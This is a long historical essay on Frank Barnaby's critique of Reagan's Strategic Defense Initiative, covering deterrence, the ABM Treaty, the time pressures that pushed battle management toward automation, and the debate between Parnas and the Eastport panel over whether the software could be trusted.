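# Frank Barnaby's critique of the Strategic Defense Initiative and automated battle management

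## Who was Frank Barnaby, and what was he arguing against?

Frank Barnaby (1927–2020) was a British nuclear physicist who left weapons work in the 1950s and later became a leading analyst of the arms race. In the mid-1980s he was one of the British critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a US research programme for a partly space-based defence against nuclear ballistic missiles. President Ronald Reagan announced the plan in March 1983, opponents nicknamed it "Star Wars", and the Clinton administration ended it in 1993 with no shield in orbit. Barnaby mainly argued that computers would have to run such a shield without human intervention, and that the shield would upset the balance of threats that kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other.

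### Barnaby's career

Barnaby joined the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston, where Britain designed its nuclear weapons, in 1951, a year before the first British atomic test. He left in 1957 to lecture at University College London, and also served on the scientific staff of the Medical Research Council. Around the end of the 1960s he was executive secretary of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. From 1971 to 1981 he directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that publishes research on armaments and disarmament. In its notice of his death, SIPRI (2020) credits him with advancing its work on nuclear arms control and supervising its yearbook. He also convened experts on the first two review conferences of the Non-Proliferation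 Treaty, in 1975 and 1980. He was then a guest professor at VU University in Amsterdam until 1985, held a visiting chair at the University of Minnesota that year, and worked as a freelance defence analyst.

Barnaby had worked in a weapons laboratory and had then spent ten years running a major public source of information on the superpowers' arsenals. Few campaigners against nuclear weapons had comparable experience. He was also already familiar with missile defence. According to the reference entry *Barnaby, Charles Frank*, he and A. Boserup edited a volume on anti-ballistic missile systems in 1970, two years before the superpowers agreed to limit them.

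Barnaby trained as a physicist and never held a post in computing. He could write with authority about warheads, missiles and the effects of a laser beam, but he was not an expert on whether a very large computer program would work the first time it was needed, so that part of his case depends on evidence from people who built such programs.

### Deterrence and the ABM Treaty

By 1983 both superpowers had long relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive a first strike, an attack meant to destroy a country's nuclear forces before it can use them. Strategists use the term crisis stability for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it expects war.

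Missile defences complicate this arrangement, so the two governments had restricted them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains that a country facing a missile defence has an incentive to build more missiles to overwhelm it, so an unlimited defence on one side leads to an arms race in offensive weapons. Each party agreed in Article I not to build a missile defence of its national territory, and in Article V not to develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land (The Christian Science Monitor, *ABM Treaty excerpts*). The treaty took effect in October 1972 and the United States withdrew from it in June 2002 (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*), so it was binding law throughout Barnaby's campaign. The United States could fund research into a space-based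 shield, but it could not deploy one without amending the treaty, leaving it or breaking it.

### Reagan's speech

Reagan announced the plan on television on 23 March 1983, at the end of an address that mainly defended his military budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004) estimated that about four-fifths of the speech concerned other matters. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) granted that "stability through offensive threat" had worked, and that the United States and its allies had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades. He offered an alternative to living under that threat. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* quoted his appeal to the scientists who had produced nuclear weapons to find a way to make them "impotent and obsolete".

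The nickname came a day later, when Senator Edward Kennedy told the Senate that the president was promoting "reckless Star Wars schemes". Some of Reagan's supporters adopted the phrase immediately, according to History Today's *Ronald Reagan and Star Wars*, and the programme had no official name until the spring of 1984. Stimmer, in *Star Wars or Strategic Defense Initiative*, argues that constant use made the label a neutral shorthand. Its presence in the title of Barnaby's book therefore doesn't prove hostility to the programme.

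In his speech, Reagan had talked of leaving retaliation behind. Thirteen months later, the Pentagon's head of research introduced the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) with the more modest aim of giving future presidents the option to strengthen deterrence through a mix of offensive and defensive forces. Yet a year after that, *Strategic Defense Initiative* by Gerold Yonas (1985), who had chaired the beam-weapons panel in the study behind the Pentagon document, still described research into ways of protecting populations against a massive first strike. A shield over cities would have to be nearly perfect, whereas one meant only to make a Soviet planner less sure of success could let many warheads through. Any criticism of SDI, including Barnaby's, has to be read in light of which of these two aims it addressed.

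### How the shield was supposed to work

The Department of Defense document is a public summary of a classified study by more than fifty scientists and engineers under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA. They divided a missile's flight into four phases:

- **Boost phase.** The rockets burn for the first few minutes and lift the missile out of the atmosphere. The exhaust is intensely bright, so sensors can find it easily, and all the warheads are still on one vehicle.
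- **Post-boost phase.** A small manoeuvring platform, or "bus", releases the warheads one by one on separate paths, along with decoys.
- **Midcourse phase.** Warheads, decoys and debris coast through space together. This is the longest phase, but the defence must pick out the real warheads from a large cloud of objects.
- **Terminal phase.** The objects re-enter the atmosphere and air drag begins to act on them. Interceptors at this stage can each protect only a limited area.

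The team wanted weapons and sensors for every phase of a missile's flight. Satellites would watch the launch areas around the clock. Infrared sensors in space would follow the cold warheads in midcourse, and aircraft flying above the clouds would pick them up again as they came down. The candidate weapons included lasers that would burn a hole in the missile and others that would crush it with the shock wave from a single giant pulse. Beams of neutral particles would wreck its internal components. Homing projectiles, launched by rockets or electromagnetic guns, would collide with the target. The team left bombers and cruise missiles out of the study, so even a perfect system of this design would not have made all nuclear weapons obsolete.

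The case for several layers was arithmetical. If three layers each let through a tenth of what reaches them, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, gets past all three. The Department of Defense judged that three such layers would probably cost less than one layer that was 99.9 percent effective. The largest attack the team considered involved more than 3,000 missiles and 30,000 warheads, and 0.1 percent of 30,000 is 30 warheads. But if each layer lets through a fifth instead of a tenth, 0.8 percent, or 240 warheads, get through. The multiplication also holds only if the layers fail independently. The team defended that assumption by arguing that any one Soviet countermeasure would affect only one phase, but a fault in something the layers shared would weaken all of them.

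The boost phase mattered most. A future missile might release tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so destroying it early could leave the later layers with a hundred or more fewer objects to deal with. The team concluded that the defence's ability to cope with an unlimited attack depended strongly on this first layer. The layer would also have very little time and potentially a great many targets, which the team said was why efficient surveillance and battle management were needed.

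Battle management means tracking missiles, assigning weapons to them, ordering fire and checking for kills. In SDI, computers and communications links would do this. The programs would sort the raw sensor data and keep a file on every object that might be a threat. They would then assign weapons to targets under preset rules of engagement, and reassign them whenever the situation changed significantly. Each layer of the defense would have its own computers and rules and would run semi-autonomously, passing its tracks on to the next. The team expected the software to be harder to develop than the hardware, and estimated that it would take around 10 million lines of code, which would have to work "reliably, safely, and predictably".

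Officials and supporters described a system with human commanders in charge. The Fletcher team wrote of options open to "the commander" in each phase. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that backed the programme, included among the system's jobs giving human commanders the means to manage the whole. Barnaby's first charge therefore contradicted the programme's supporters on whether a commander could do anything useful in the time available.

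### Britain and "What on Earth Is Star Wars?"

British ministers avoided significant public comment for 14 months after Reagan's speech, according to the historian Holger Nehring's introductory paper for Kandiah and Staerck's *The British Response to SDI* (2005). On 22 December 1984 Margaret Thatcher met Reagan at Camp David and announced her support for the research, along with four agreed points: the West sought balance, not superiority; deployment would have to be negotiated because of treaty obligations; the aim was to enhance deterrence, not undercut it; and East–West talks should seek security with fewer offensive weapons on both sides. The second and third points answered, at least on paper, the fear that a shield would destabilise deterrence.

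Thatcher praised the programme before the US Congress in February 1985. Less than a month later her foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, gave a speech in London that many listeners took as thinly veiled criticism of it. Later in March the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, formally invited the allies to take part in the research, and Britain joined on 6 December.

David Caplin, a physicist at Imperial College London and a founder of Scientists Against Nuclear Arms, helped to organise a petition of scientists against SDI. The historian and peace campaigner E. P. Thompson edited *Star Wars* (1985), a critical collection with chapters on the Soviet missile defence programme and on SDI's effects on disarmament. Phillipupillai's (1987) review of that book describes a different worry among European governments, that a United States safe behind a shield would detach itself from Europe's defence.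 NZPA-AFP's *‘Star wars gamble’* reported that the defence publisher Jane's had called the shield a dubious and expensive gamble in its aviation yearbook. Lord Chalfont, a former Foreign Office minister, subtitled his own *Star Wars* (1985) "suicide or survival?". By the end of 1986, the artificial intelligence researcher Richard Ennals had published another *Star Wars* (1986), which covered the computing side of the argument. His own field had become central to the defence plan.

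Barnaby's *What on earth is star wars?* (1986) is subtitled "a guide to the Strategic Defence Initiative". The London firm Fourth Estate published it as a 192-page paperback with sixteen pages of plates, an index and a short bibliography. The title and format suggest a general readership. Some lists of his works date the book to 1987, but the State Library of New South Wales and Texas A&M University both catalogue it under 1986.

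There is little evidence of how the book was received. A 1987 article on SDI in the journal *World Futures* cites pages 85 to 88 and lists the book first among its recommended "comprehensive introductions", next to a technical and political assessment by Sidney Drell, Philip Farley and David Holloway of Stanford. At least one scholar therefore thought the book sound enough to recommend as an introduction, though that is not the same as treating it as original research.

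The full text of the book does not appear to be online, nor does that of Barnaby's *The Automated Battlefield* (1986), which covers Star Wars as part of a wider argument about war fought by machines. Catalogues, citations and a Publishers Weekly notice of *The Automated Battlefield* establish what the two books are about but give little of their reasoning. The accessible sources for Barnaby's own words on SDI are shorter pieces.

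In *British Research and Star Wars*, an article written about 1987 for the magazine *The Scientist*, Barnaby said that SDI money appealed to British laboratories because they were short of funds, since more than half of the government's £4.6 billion research budget went to military projects. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary who signed the participation agreement, had predicted that SDI would bring Britain $1.5 billion of business. Barnaby reported that about $30 million, or 2 percent of that sum, had arrived, and that British researchers could expect very little more.

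## Why would computers have to run the shield without human intervention?

### Barnaby's claim

Barnaby set out his views on war without soldiers in *The Automated Battlefield*. Publishers Weekly's reviewer reported that Barnaby thought warfare could become completely automated within 20 or 30 years, with machines and computerised missiles fighting and "no direct human intervention". The wording is the reviewer's, but "direct" matters because a commander who switches a weapon on and watches it work has intervened, though not directly in any particular shot.

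A forecast about warfare in general doesn't explain why this particular shield would have to run itself. Other critics argued that people would have too little time to run it. In the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, Borning (1987) wrote that the defence would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch. He concluded that people could have a minimal role at best, and that national leaders would have virtually no chance to decide. Barnaby's claim depends heavily on whether Borning was right, and official studies from the 1980s contain enough figures to check.

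### A time budget for the boost phase

*SDI* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, gives a hypothetical example of how the system would attack a rising missile. Infrared telescopes on satellites detect the hot exhaust. Computers open a "track file", a running record of the missile's position, and compare tracks from two satellites to confirm that both are following the same object. They work out which orbiting carriers have interceptors within range, match an interceptor to the missile and send it a flight plan. The carrier checks the interceptor, opens the launch tube, ejects the interceptor, points it and lights its motor. The computers keep sending course corrections until the interceptor can home in by itself. The system can stop the missile in its boost phase only if all of this happens before the missile's rockets burn out.

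Critics and supporters of SDI broadly agreed on how long the rockets burned. An earlier Office of Technology Assessment study gave three to five minutes as typical for an intercontinental missile. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense*, which supported the programme, also gave a boost phase of up to five minutes. Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, used a hypothetical future Soviet missile with the flight profile of the American MX. Its first two stages burned for 55 seconds each, the first taking it to 22 kilometres and the second to 82 kilometres, before the third stage took over.

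The defence would spend part of this time on computing. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 5 to 10 seconds might pass between a sensor's observation and the order to fire, while processors analysed the signal and updated the track file. The interceptor's flight would take much longer. At 8 kilometres per second, it would need 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometres. Whatever remained would be available for detecting the launch and for any human decision:

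time left = boost phase − computing time − (distance ÷ interceptor speed)

The table below applies this sum to boost phases of three lengths. The calculation is not Barnaby's. It combines the congressional agency's figures, allows 10 seconds for computing and assumes a constant interceptor speed of 8 kilometres per second.

| Length of boost phase | Interceptor 1,000 km away (125 s flight) | Interceptor 2,000 km away (250 s flight) |
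|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 165 seconds left | 40 seconds left |
| 3 minutes | 45 seconds left | arrives 80 seconds too late |
| 1 minute | arrives 75 seconds too late | arrives 200 seconds too late |

These figures are generous, because the time left also has to cover the delay between ignition and first detection, and the checks on the interceptor before launch. In the best case, an officer already at a console might have about two minutes to approve a single order to open fire. If one officer had to approve each shot separately, 165 seconds would allow about a twentieth of a second for each of the 3,000 missiles in the Department of Defense study's largest attack. A hundred officers dividing the work would have five or six seconds per missile, and they would also have to avoid sending two interceptors after one target and none after another.

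Faster-burning rockets would leave much less time to intercept them. The Office of Technology Assessment reported studies suggesting that designers could cut the boost phase to about one minute. After 10 seconds of computing, an interceptor would have 50 seconds to fly, enough to cover 400 kilometres. Even that assumes that satellites detected the launch instantly and that no one took time to make a decision. A defender could put more interceptors in orbit so that some were always close, but this would gain only seconds.

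Lasers would avoid the interceptors' long flight. At a range of 2,000 kilometres, about 13 milliseconds would pass between light leaving the target and the beam reaching it. A three-minute boost phase would leave up to 170 seconds for detection, decision and the attack itself, and a one-minute boost phase about 50. A laser that has to destroy several missiles in turn needs much of that time for firing, so each second spent waiting for permission reduces the number it can attack. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that faster Soviet missiles would probably make such beam weapons necessary. Even with more funding than the programme had so far received, it did not expect research to establish before the mid-to-late 1990s whether they could be deployed between 2005 and 2015. The weapons proposed for the first shield were interceptors, which left less time.

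Commanders could not easily gain time by waiting until after the boost phase to attack the "bus" that releases the warheads. To catch most buses before they had emptied, the system would have to launch its interceptors while the missiles were still boosting. Commanders would have more time only in midcourse. An intercontinental missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to reach its target, and they could use some of that time to assess the attack and change tactics. They still could not examine every target, because the defence might face hundreds of thousands of decoys. Lack of time is therefore a strong argument for automation in the boost phase and a weaker one later, when the volume of data is the main reason to leave individual shots to computers.

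### Approving, activating or staying out

People could be involved in such a system to different degrees. A person might approve each shot, or might switch the system on in advance and leave the computers to choose targets and fire. The computers might also do everything, including judging that an attack had begun.

The time budget makes shot-by-shot approval unworkable in the boost phase, and the designs of the period did not depend on it. The Office of Technology Assessment found four points at which the proposed designs might let people intervene:

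- moving the system from its peacetime state to alert;
- releasing the weapons;
- switching to a back-up for one of the algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that the battle computers follow;
- choosing from a prepared set of tactics for the terminal phase, after seeing how the earlier phases had gone.

None of these involves a person choosing a target. The change to alert status is the easiest to leave to people, because they could take minutes or hours over it, whereas the computers would work in fractions of a second. The agency expected that once the battle had started, response times and the volume of data would "severely limit the opportunities for human intervention".

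Barnaby's claim that computers would fight the battle without direct human intervention holds even if people activate the shield in advance. If a general puts it on alert on Monday and it opens fire on Tuesday, the computers still fight without that intervention. Some critics went further. Newquist (1987), a consultant on artificial intelligence writing in the trade paper *Computerworld*, argued that people would have no time "to judge whether to activate weapons". That is true of an attack without warning, but in a crisis that built up over days, a government could activate the system long before the first launch.

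An attack without warning is harder to fit into this scheme. In the congressional agency's example, the computers would authorise firing "based on direction from higher authority if available, or as pre-authorized if not". One rule in the example is that if three or more missiles rise within one minute, the computers order the interceptors to launch when they detect a fourth. Under such a rule, the people who chose those numbers, rather than anyone on duty that day, made the decision to fire, perhaps years earlier and without knowing what the circumstances would be.

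The designers therefore had to choose between a shield that waits for a human order to go on alert and one that is always ready to fire. Waiting for an order keeps a person in charge, but the shield might be switched off when a surprise attack comes. A shield that is always ready can meet a surprise attack, but in the first minutes it is hard to distinguish from one with no person involved. The remaining human role would be to switch it off if something looked wrong, and an operator would have no more time for that than for approving the first shot. Barnaby's claim is strongest against a permanently ready shield, which a government would also want if it feared a first strike without warning. Such readiness would be dangerous if the shield fired by mistake and the other side took this for the start of an attack.

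### What American officials and advisers said

By late 1987, the official plan for a first-phase system was for people at designated centres in the United States to control all its layers, under what officials called "man-in-the-loop" command. In the Heritage Foundation's paper on battle management, Jarrell (1989) also described human commanders managing the system.

These assurances conflict with Barnaby's claim less than they appear to. People could manage the system while leaving every shot to computers, and a person could be "in the loop" by releasing all the weapons with one order, after which the computers would fight the boost-phase battle. The assurances would contradict him only if they meant that a person would judge individual targets, which the available time doesn't allow, or that the system would never fire on authority given beforehand. The arrangement for pre-authorised firing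 in the 1988 study suggests that it could.

Officials and their advisers also expected machines to take over some of the judgement. Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told an Air Force Association symposium that artificial intelligence might make possible satellites that worked for months and years "without human intervention". *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a master's thesis by an Air Force captain (Gozzo, 1985), quotes the remark. Cooper was talking about military space operations in general, and a satellite can operate unattended for years without being authorised to fire. His remark is evidence of how much independence officials wanted satellites to have, but not that SDI would open fire without human approval.

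Gozzo interviewed people in the Department of Defense about where artificial intelligence could help SDI's battle management. Their answers included classifying events, telling real targets from false ones, allocating weapons and sensors, and responding in real time. A human commander would want to use judgement on these same matters. Gozzo warned that she had collected opinions, not established facts, and she interviewed only people inside the department.

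The Pentagon's scientific advisers had already backed the idea. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) listed battle management and ballistic missile defence among the seven uses of advanced computing with the highest military payoff. The task force acknowledged that the technology had far to go, since a laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to answer, while a life-or-death application needed 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. Its members disagreed about how soon anyone could close that gap. Their report supports Barnaby's view of the direction of military planning but gives less support to any confident date for full automation.

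### *The Automated Battlefield*

Barnaby's forecast of 20 or 30 years pointed to about 2006 to 2016. The Publishers Weekly reviewer reported it as a forecast of what would be possible, which does not mean armies would choose to fight that way. A bookseller's summary of the British edition gives two reasons why Barnaby expected people to leave the front line. War was becoming too lethal and terrible for people to face, physically or psychologically, and advances in robotics, computing and electronics meant machines could do the soldier's work far more effectively.

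That summary describes a land battle in which an invader attacks with robot-driven tanks and remotely piloted aircraft. The defender replies with missiles "chosen, fired and controlled by computers", while commanders follow events on television screens, using information from satellites, unmanned aircraft and sensors in the ground. Barnaby pointed out that some of the equipment already existed. American forces had used ground sensors in Vietnam, similar devices were in place on the Irish border, and remotely piloted aircraft were flying over Lebanon.

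In this picture, commanders still study the information and direct the battle, while computers pick the targets and fire the missiles. The arrangement resembles a shield that a person has switched on in advance, but the time available differs. A general facing a tank column may have hours to change plans or call off an attack, whereas a commander facing a missile in its boost phase has a few minutes at most.

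Barnaby also thought that the new weapons favoured the defender, because they made defence unusually cost-effective. He therefore argued for non-provocative defence, meaning armed forces able to defend a country's own territory but not to attack another's. Since this alternative relied on the same kind of technology as SDI, he can't have objected to SDI simply because its weapons were automated. A critic could fairly ask why he found computers unacceptable in orbit when he expected them to choose targets on a battlefield. Possible reasons are the shortage of time and the presence of nuclear weapons on both sides.

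Barnaby also saw risks in automating war on the ground. According to Publishers Weekly, he discussed whether machines could distinguish combatants from noncombatants, and whether letting them "kill humans with nonchalance and without regret" would bring an age of "new barbarism". These questions apply more to the ground battlefield than to the shield, whose targets would be unmanned rockets and warheads. The comparable problem for the shield is recognising an attack correctly. Newquist worried that the system might mistake dead satellites or large fires on the ground for missiles.

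The Publishers Weekly reviewer liked the book and found Barnaby persuasive in arguing that non-provocative defence made more sense than the superpowers' offensive strategies. Albert Bottoms reviewed it for a professional military readership in the *Naval War College Review* in 1987.

### More autonomy in orbit

SDI's designers moved further towards automation after Barnaby's two books appeared. The system they had studied in the 1980s grouped interceptors in orbiting modules, which handled housekeeping and some of the battle functions. In 1990, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense*, a history of the programme, the SDI organisation chose a different design called Brilliant Pebbles, with many "highly autonomous interceptors floating independently in orbit". Officials expected the change to cut the cost of a first-phase system from $69 billion to about $55 billion, and they counted autonomy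 among its military advantages. The new design gave more of the work to machines in orbit, as Barnaby had expected, but it did not in itself remove people from the decision to fire, because an interceptor that is independent of its neighbours may still need a human order. The programme ended in 1994 for lack of funding, as official interest shifted to shorter-range missiles.

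## Could the battle-management software have been trusted?

Barnaby's available writings don't make clear what he thought about the reliability of SDI's software, or whether he drew on computer scientists' work. But his case depended on how reliable the software was. If computers had to fight the boost-phase battle without direct human intervention, the shield could be no better than their programs. An operator might switch off a system that was firing at the wrong objects, but could not make it attack missiles it had failed to recognise.

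### Parnas's argument

In 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran the programme for the Pentagon, set up a panel on computing for battle management. One member, David Parnas, had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years. He resigned on 28 June and explained why in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). According to The New York Times (1985), he reached his conclusions after the panel's first meeting, so his argument can't have depended on the details of any one design.

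Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the load or signal causes a small change in the result, so engineers can calculate how the whole will behave. But a slightly different input can send a program down a path nobody has tried, and there are too many paths to test them all. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a calculation that testing every possible sum on an eight-digit calculator's addition program would take 1.3 billion years at one sum a second. Computer chips also have huge numbers of states, but they consist largely of small circuits repeated many times, so engineers can test each kind of circuit fully, whereas software has little such repetition.

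Programmers make software useful through trial and error. They run a program, correct what goes wrong, and release it once new errors appear slowly enough for managers to accept. Parnas argued that SDI's programmers could not rely on this process because only a nuclear attack would provide realistic conditions for testing the whole system. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software needed ground tests and then flights that closely imitated battle, and errors still appeared in combat.

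The programmers also could not know what the software would face. Assumptions about the targets determine how a weapons-aiming program recognises them, how often it takes measurements and how it filters out noise. The Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys, even on the day of battle, and could destroy or jam some of the sensors and computers the program relied on. Parnas had seen software keep working despite failures, but only where experience showed what was likely to fail, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought SDI met none of these conditions.

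There would also be no time for repairs, because a missile attack would be over in less than an hour. Programmers had debugged earlier military software in the field. The Navy flew them out to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* gives a later example of why such repairs matter. In 2007 the computers of six F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first flight from Hawaii to Japan. The pilots followed their tankers home in clear weather, and programmers fixed the fault within 48 hours.

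Parnas did not expect new techniques to save the project. Researchers could prove mathematically that a program met its specification, but the proofs he had seen by 1985 covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI. Expert systems, a type of artificial intelligence program then popular, followed rules taken from human specialists, but he doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

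Parnas argued that the software might have worked, but that the United States could never have had good reason to believe so before the day it was needed. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he concluded that an untrustworthy shield would not allow the country to abandon deterrence. This is a strong objection to Reagan's hope of making nuclear weapons obsolete, but a weaker one to the Pentagon's more modest aim of making a Soviet planner less sure of success, because a shield that might work could do that.

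### How large would the program have been?

Estimates of the software's size differed more than tenfold, partly because they counted different things. A news article in *Science* in April 1985 put the requirement at up to 100 million lines of error-free code. The Heritage Foundation later gathered lower figures from congressional hearings, the pro-SDI George C. Marshall Institute, and private estimates for the Brilliant Pebbles design.

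| Source of estimate | What it covered | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Fletcher study, 1984 | Battle management | about 10 million |
| *Science*, 1985 | SDI's computer network | up to 100 million |
| SDI office, 1987 | All SDI software | 20–40 million |
| SDI office, 1987 | Battle management alone | 4–6 million |
| Marshall Institute, 1987 | Boost-phase defence from space | well under 2 million |
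| Private estimates, 1989 | Brilliant Pebbles | 700,000 |

Size estimates for existing systems were no more reliable. The Heritage Foundation put Aegis, the Navy's ship-defence system, at 16 million lines, while the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) put it at about 2 million instructions. Barry Boehm, who devised the most popular method of estimating software costs, told the OTA that the SDI estimates he knew could easily be wrong by a factor of three. But Parnas's case did not depend only on size, because he argued that SDI's other features would make its software harder to build than that of earlier systems, whatever its length.

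### The Eastport reply

The panel that Parnas had left became known as the Eastport Study Group. It met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 and thanked him in its report. Parnas complained that none of its members had built battle-management software and that all of them stood to profit if the programme continued.

*Summer Study 1985* (1985), which the SDI office released in February 1986, concluded that the necessary computers and software could be built with technology that could be developed in the next several years. It conceded much of Parnas's case, accepting that the software would certainly contain errors, that no foreseeable breakthrough would eliminate them, and that a full-scale test would be impossible short of war.

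The group proposed redesigning the shield around its software. The contractors whose plans it examined had started with the sensors and weapons and treated battle management as an accessory that would cost less than five percent of the total. The group did not think such designs feasible. It preferred to divide the shield into "battle groups", small sets of neighbouring sensors and weapons that could each operate independently and send summaries up a chain of command. Within a battle group, sensors might compare measurements every hundredth of a second. Commanders overseeing many battle groups would need only a summary every second or so. This arrangement would duplicate some effort. In the group's preliminary simulations, weapons that chose their boost-phase targets independently needed about 20 percent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones.

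The Eastport Study Group argued that independence would also make testing easier. The United States had never fired its whole missile force at once. But if one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can assume that about four-fifths of those missiles would do so in war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. Engineers could likewise test one battle group and infer how the rest would perform. Different manufacturers could supply different groups, reducing the chance that all the groups contained the same mistake.

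### Does decentralising answer Parnas?

The Heritage Foundation based its own reply on this idea, arguing that critics had wrongly assumed a single unified program in a central computer. But Parnas described a network of computers linked to sensors and weapons, most of which would need complex programs of their own. He objected that all these parts would have to work together against an unknown attack.

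Decentralising answers part of that objection. Smaller programs are easier to write and check, and a fault in one battle group need not spread to the others. If radiation from a nuclear explosion wiped one platform's data, neighbouring platforms could keep working while it rebuilt its files. The shield would then depend less on the mid-battle repairs that Parnas thought impossible.

The inference from one battle group to the whole shield is less secure. If each of 100 groups had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, about ten would fail, and the chance of losing all 100 would be negligible. If all the groups instead used the same rule for recognising warheads, and a new Soviet decoy had a one-in-ten chance of defeating it, the average number of failures would still be ten, but there would be a one-in-ten chance of losing the entire shield. Testing the groups one at a time would not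 reveal this danger unless the testers had thought of the decoy first.

Using several manufacturers guards against programming slips, but less against a gap in the specification they all receive. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview with *Peace Magazine*, Parnas gave an example from Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence with nuclear-tipped interceptors. Its designers could not say when an interception would happen over Canada, because the software did not account for the border. Several teams could follow such a specification perfectly and produce the same omission. The Eastport Study Group saw a related risk and recommended research into how often separate teams make the same errors.

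The shield would still need some coordination in midcourse, when it would have to predict where warheads were heading so that too many did not reach any one area. The Eastport panel thought this valuable but difficult to test directly, and expected to rely on simulation. It also warned that complex computing systems can appear to work perfectly under light loads and then fail under heavy ones. A successful test against a few missiles would therefore be weak evidence that the system could handle an attack by thousands.

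### Simulation and the congressional study

Supporters of SDI had more faith in simulation. McCarthy (1985), a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote that SDI's opponents had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". He argued that simulated battles could be more complex and stressful than a real attack. The Heritage Foundation added that a program cannot distinguish simulated inputs from those produced by real missiles. It also cited Delta 180, a September 1986 experiment that tracked a rocket in space and destroyed it by collision. Programmers wrote its roughly one million lines of code in six months, and the software worked perfectly on first use.

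Delta 180 is good evidence that a large program can work the first time. But the experimenters chose the target, whereas in a war the Soviet Union would choose it. A simulated attack can also leave out a trick that the enemy uses, even if it is bigger than the real attack. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a simulator is often itself a large program, and that showing it is accurate may be as hard as checking the software it tests.

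Congress had asked the agency to judge whether SDI's software requirements were feasible. Its advisers included Parnas, Charles Seitz of the Eastport panel, and Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for Safeguard's software. In 1988 the agency found "a significant probability" that the shield would fail catastrophically in its first real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of expected performance, so a system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would stop 1,000 or fewer. By "significant" it meant large enough to take seriously, which, as the Heritage Foundation pointed out, did not mean that failure was likely.

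The agency based this judgement largely on experience with other large systems. The long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and correction. American missile defences had evolved from the gun directors of the Second World War, usually by changing one or two components at a time. The United States had written software only for terminal defence, and Safeguard's trials had involved just one or two missiles at once. SDI would add the boost and midcourse phases, with weapons never used in battle. Back-up systems could also introduce new faults. On an early launch attempt, the space shuttle's reserve computer failed to synchronise with the four main ones 20 minutes before lift-off, delaying the flight by a day.

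SDI officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the United States had deployed Minuteman missiles and Aegis without complete system tests. The agency thought Aegis too different from a full-scale shield to serve as a model for its software.

### Brilliant Pebbles and the end of SDI

Brilliant Pebbles, first proposed in 1987, took decentralisation much further than the Eastport panel had. Each of its thousands of interceptors would carry sensors and a computer as powerful as a Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the 1970s. Once a human commander had authorised firing, each interceptor would pick out a missile and steer into it with little central guidance. The plan provided two communication channels, one through a satellite and one directly between interceptors. If an enemy cut off a few interceptors, the rest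 could still fight.

Brilliant Pebbles made the software much smaller by removing much of the coordinating code, but it did not make the enemy any more predictable. Of the estimated 700,000 lines, only 100,000 to 200,000 would run the computers on the interceptors, and engineers could test that program by launching a single interceptor at a test missile. But thousands of interceptors carrying the same program would also share its mistakes, so a decoy that fooled one might fool them all. The Heritage Foundation said that a completely decentralised defence would need only 20 percent more weapons, but the Eastport Study Group had calculated that figure only for the boost phase.

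SDI ended in 1993, before anyone had run the software for a full shield against a real attack. Funding and priorities had changed, so the cancellation does not prove Parnas right, and no experiment proved the Eastport panel right. Years of peacetime operation in orbit would not have settled the dispute either, because Parnas's argument concerned the shield's first use in war. Planners did take the software risk seriously enough to change their designs. The SDI office adopted the panel's decentralised approach and later chose Brilliant Pebbles, though partly to save money.

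## Why did Barnaby think the shield would destabilise deterrence?

### The case he made in 1969

Barnaby's fullest accessible account of how missile defences affect deterrence is in *The nuclear future* (Barnaby, Williams and Williams, 1969), a June 1969 pamphlet written for the Fabian Society, a British socialist group affiliated to the Labour Party. His co-authors, a Labour MP and a lecturer in strategic studies, signed only the last chapter. Barnaby signed the first, and one of the two chapters on missile defence uses "I", so both missile-defence chapters are very probably his alone. These chapters don't show what he wrote about SDI in 1986, but he had clearly worked out a case against missile shields fourteen years before Reagan's speech proposing one. He even expected engineers to be working on space-based weapons that would hit missiles soon after launch.

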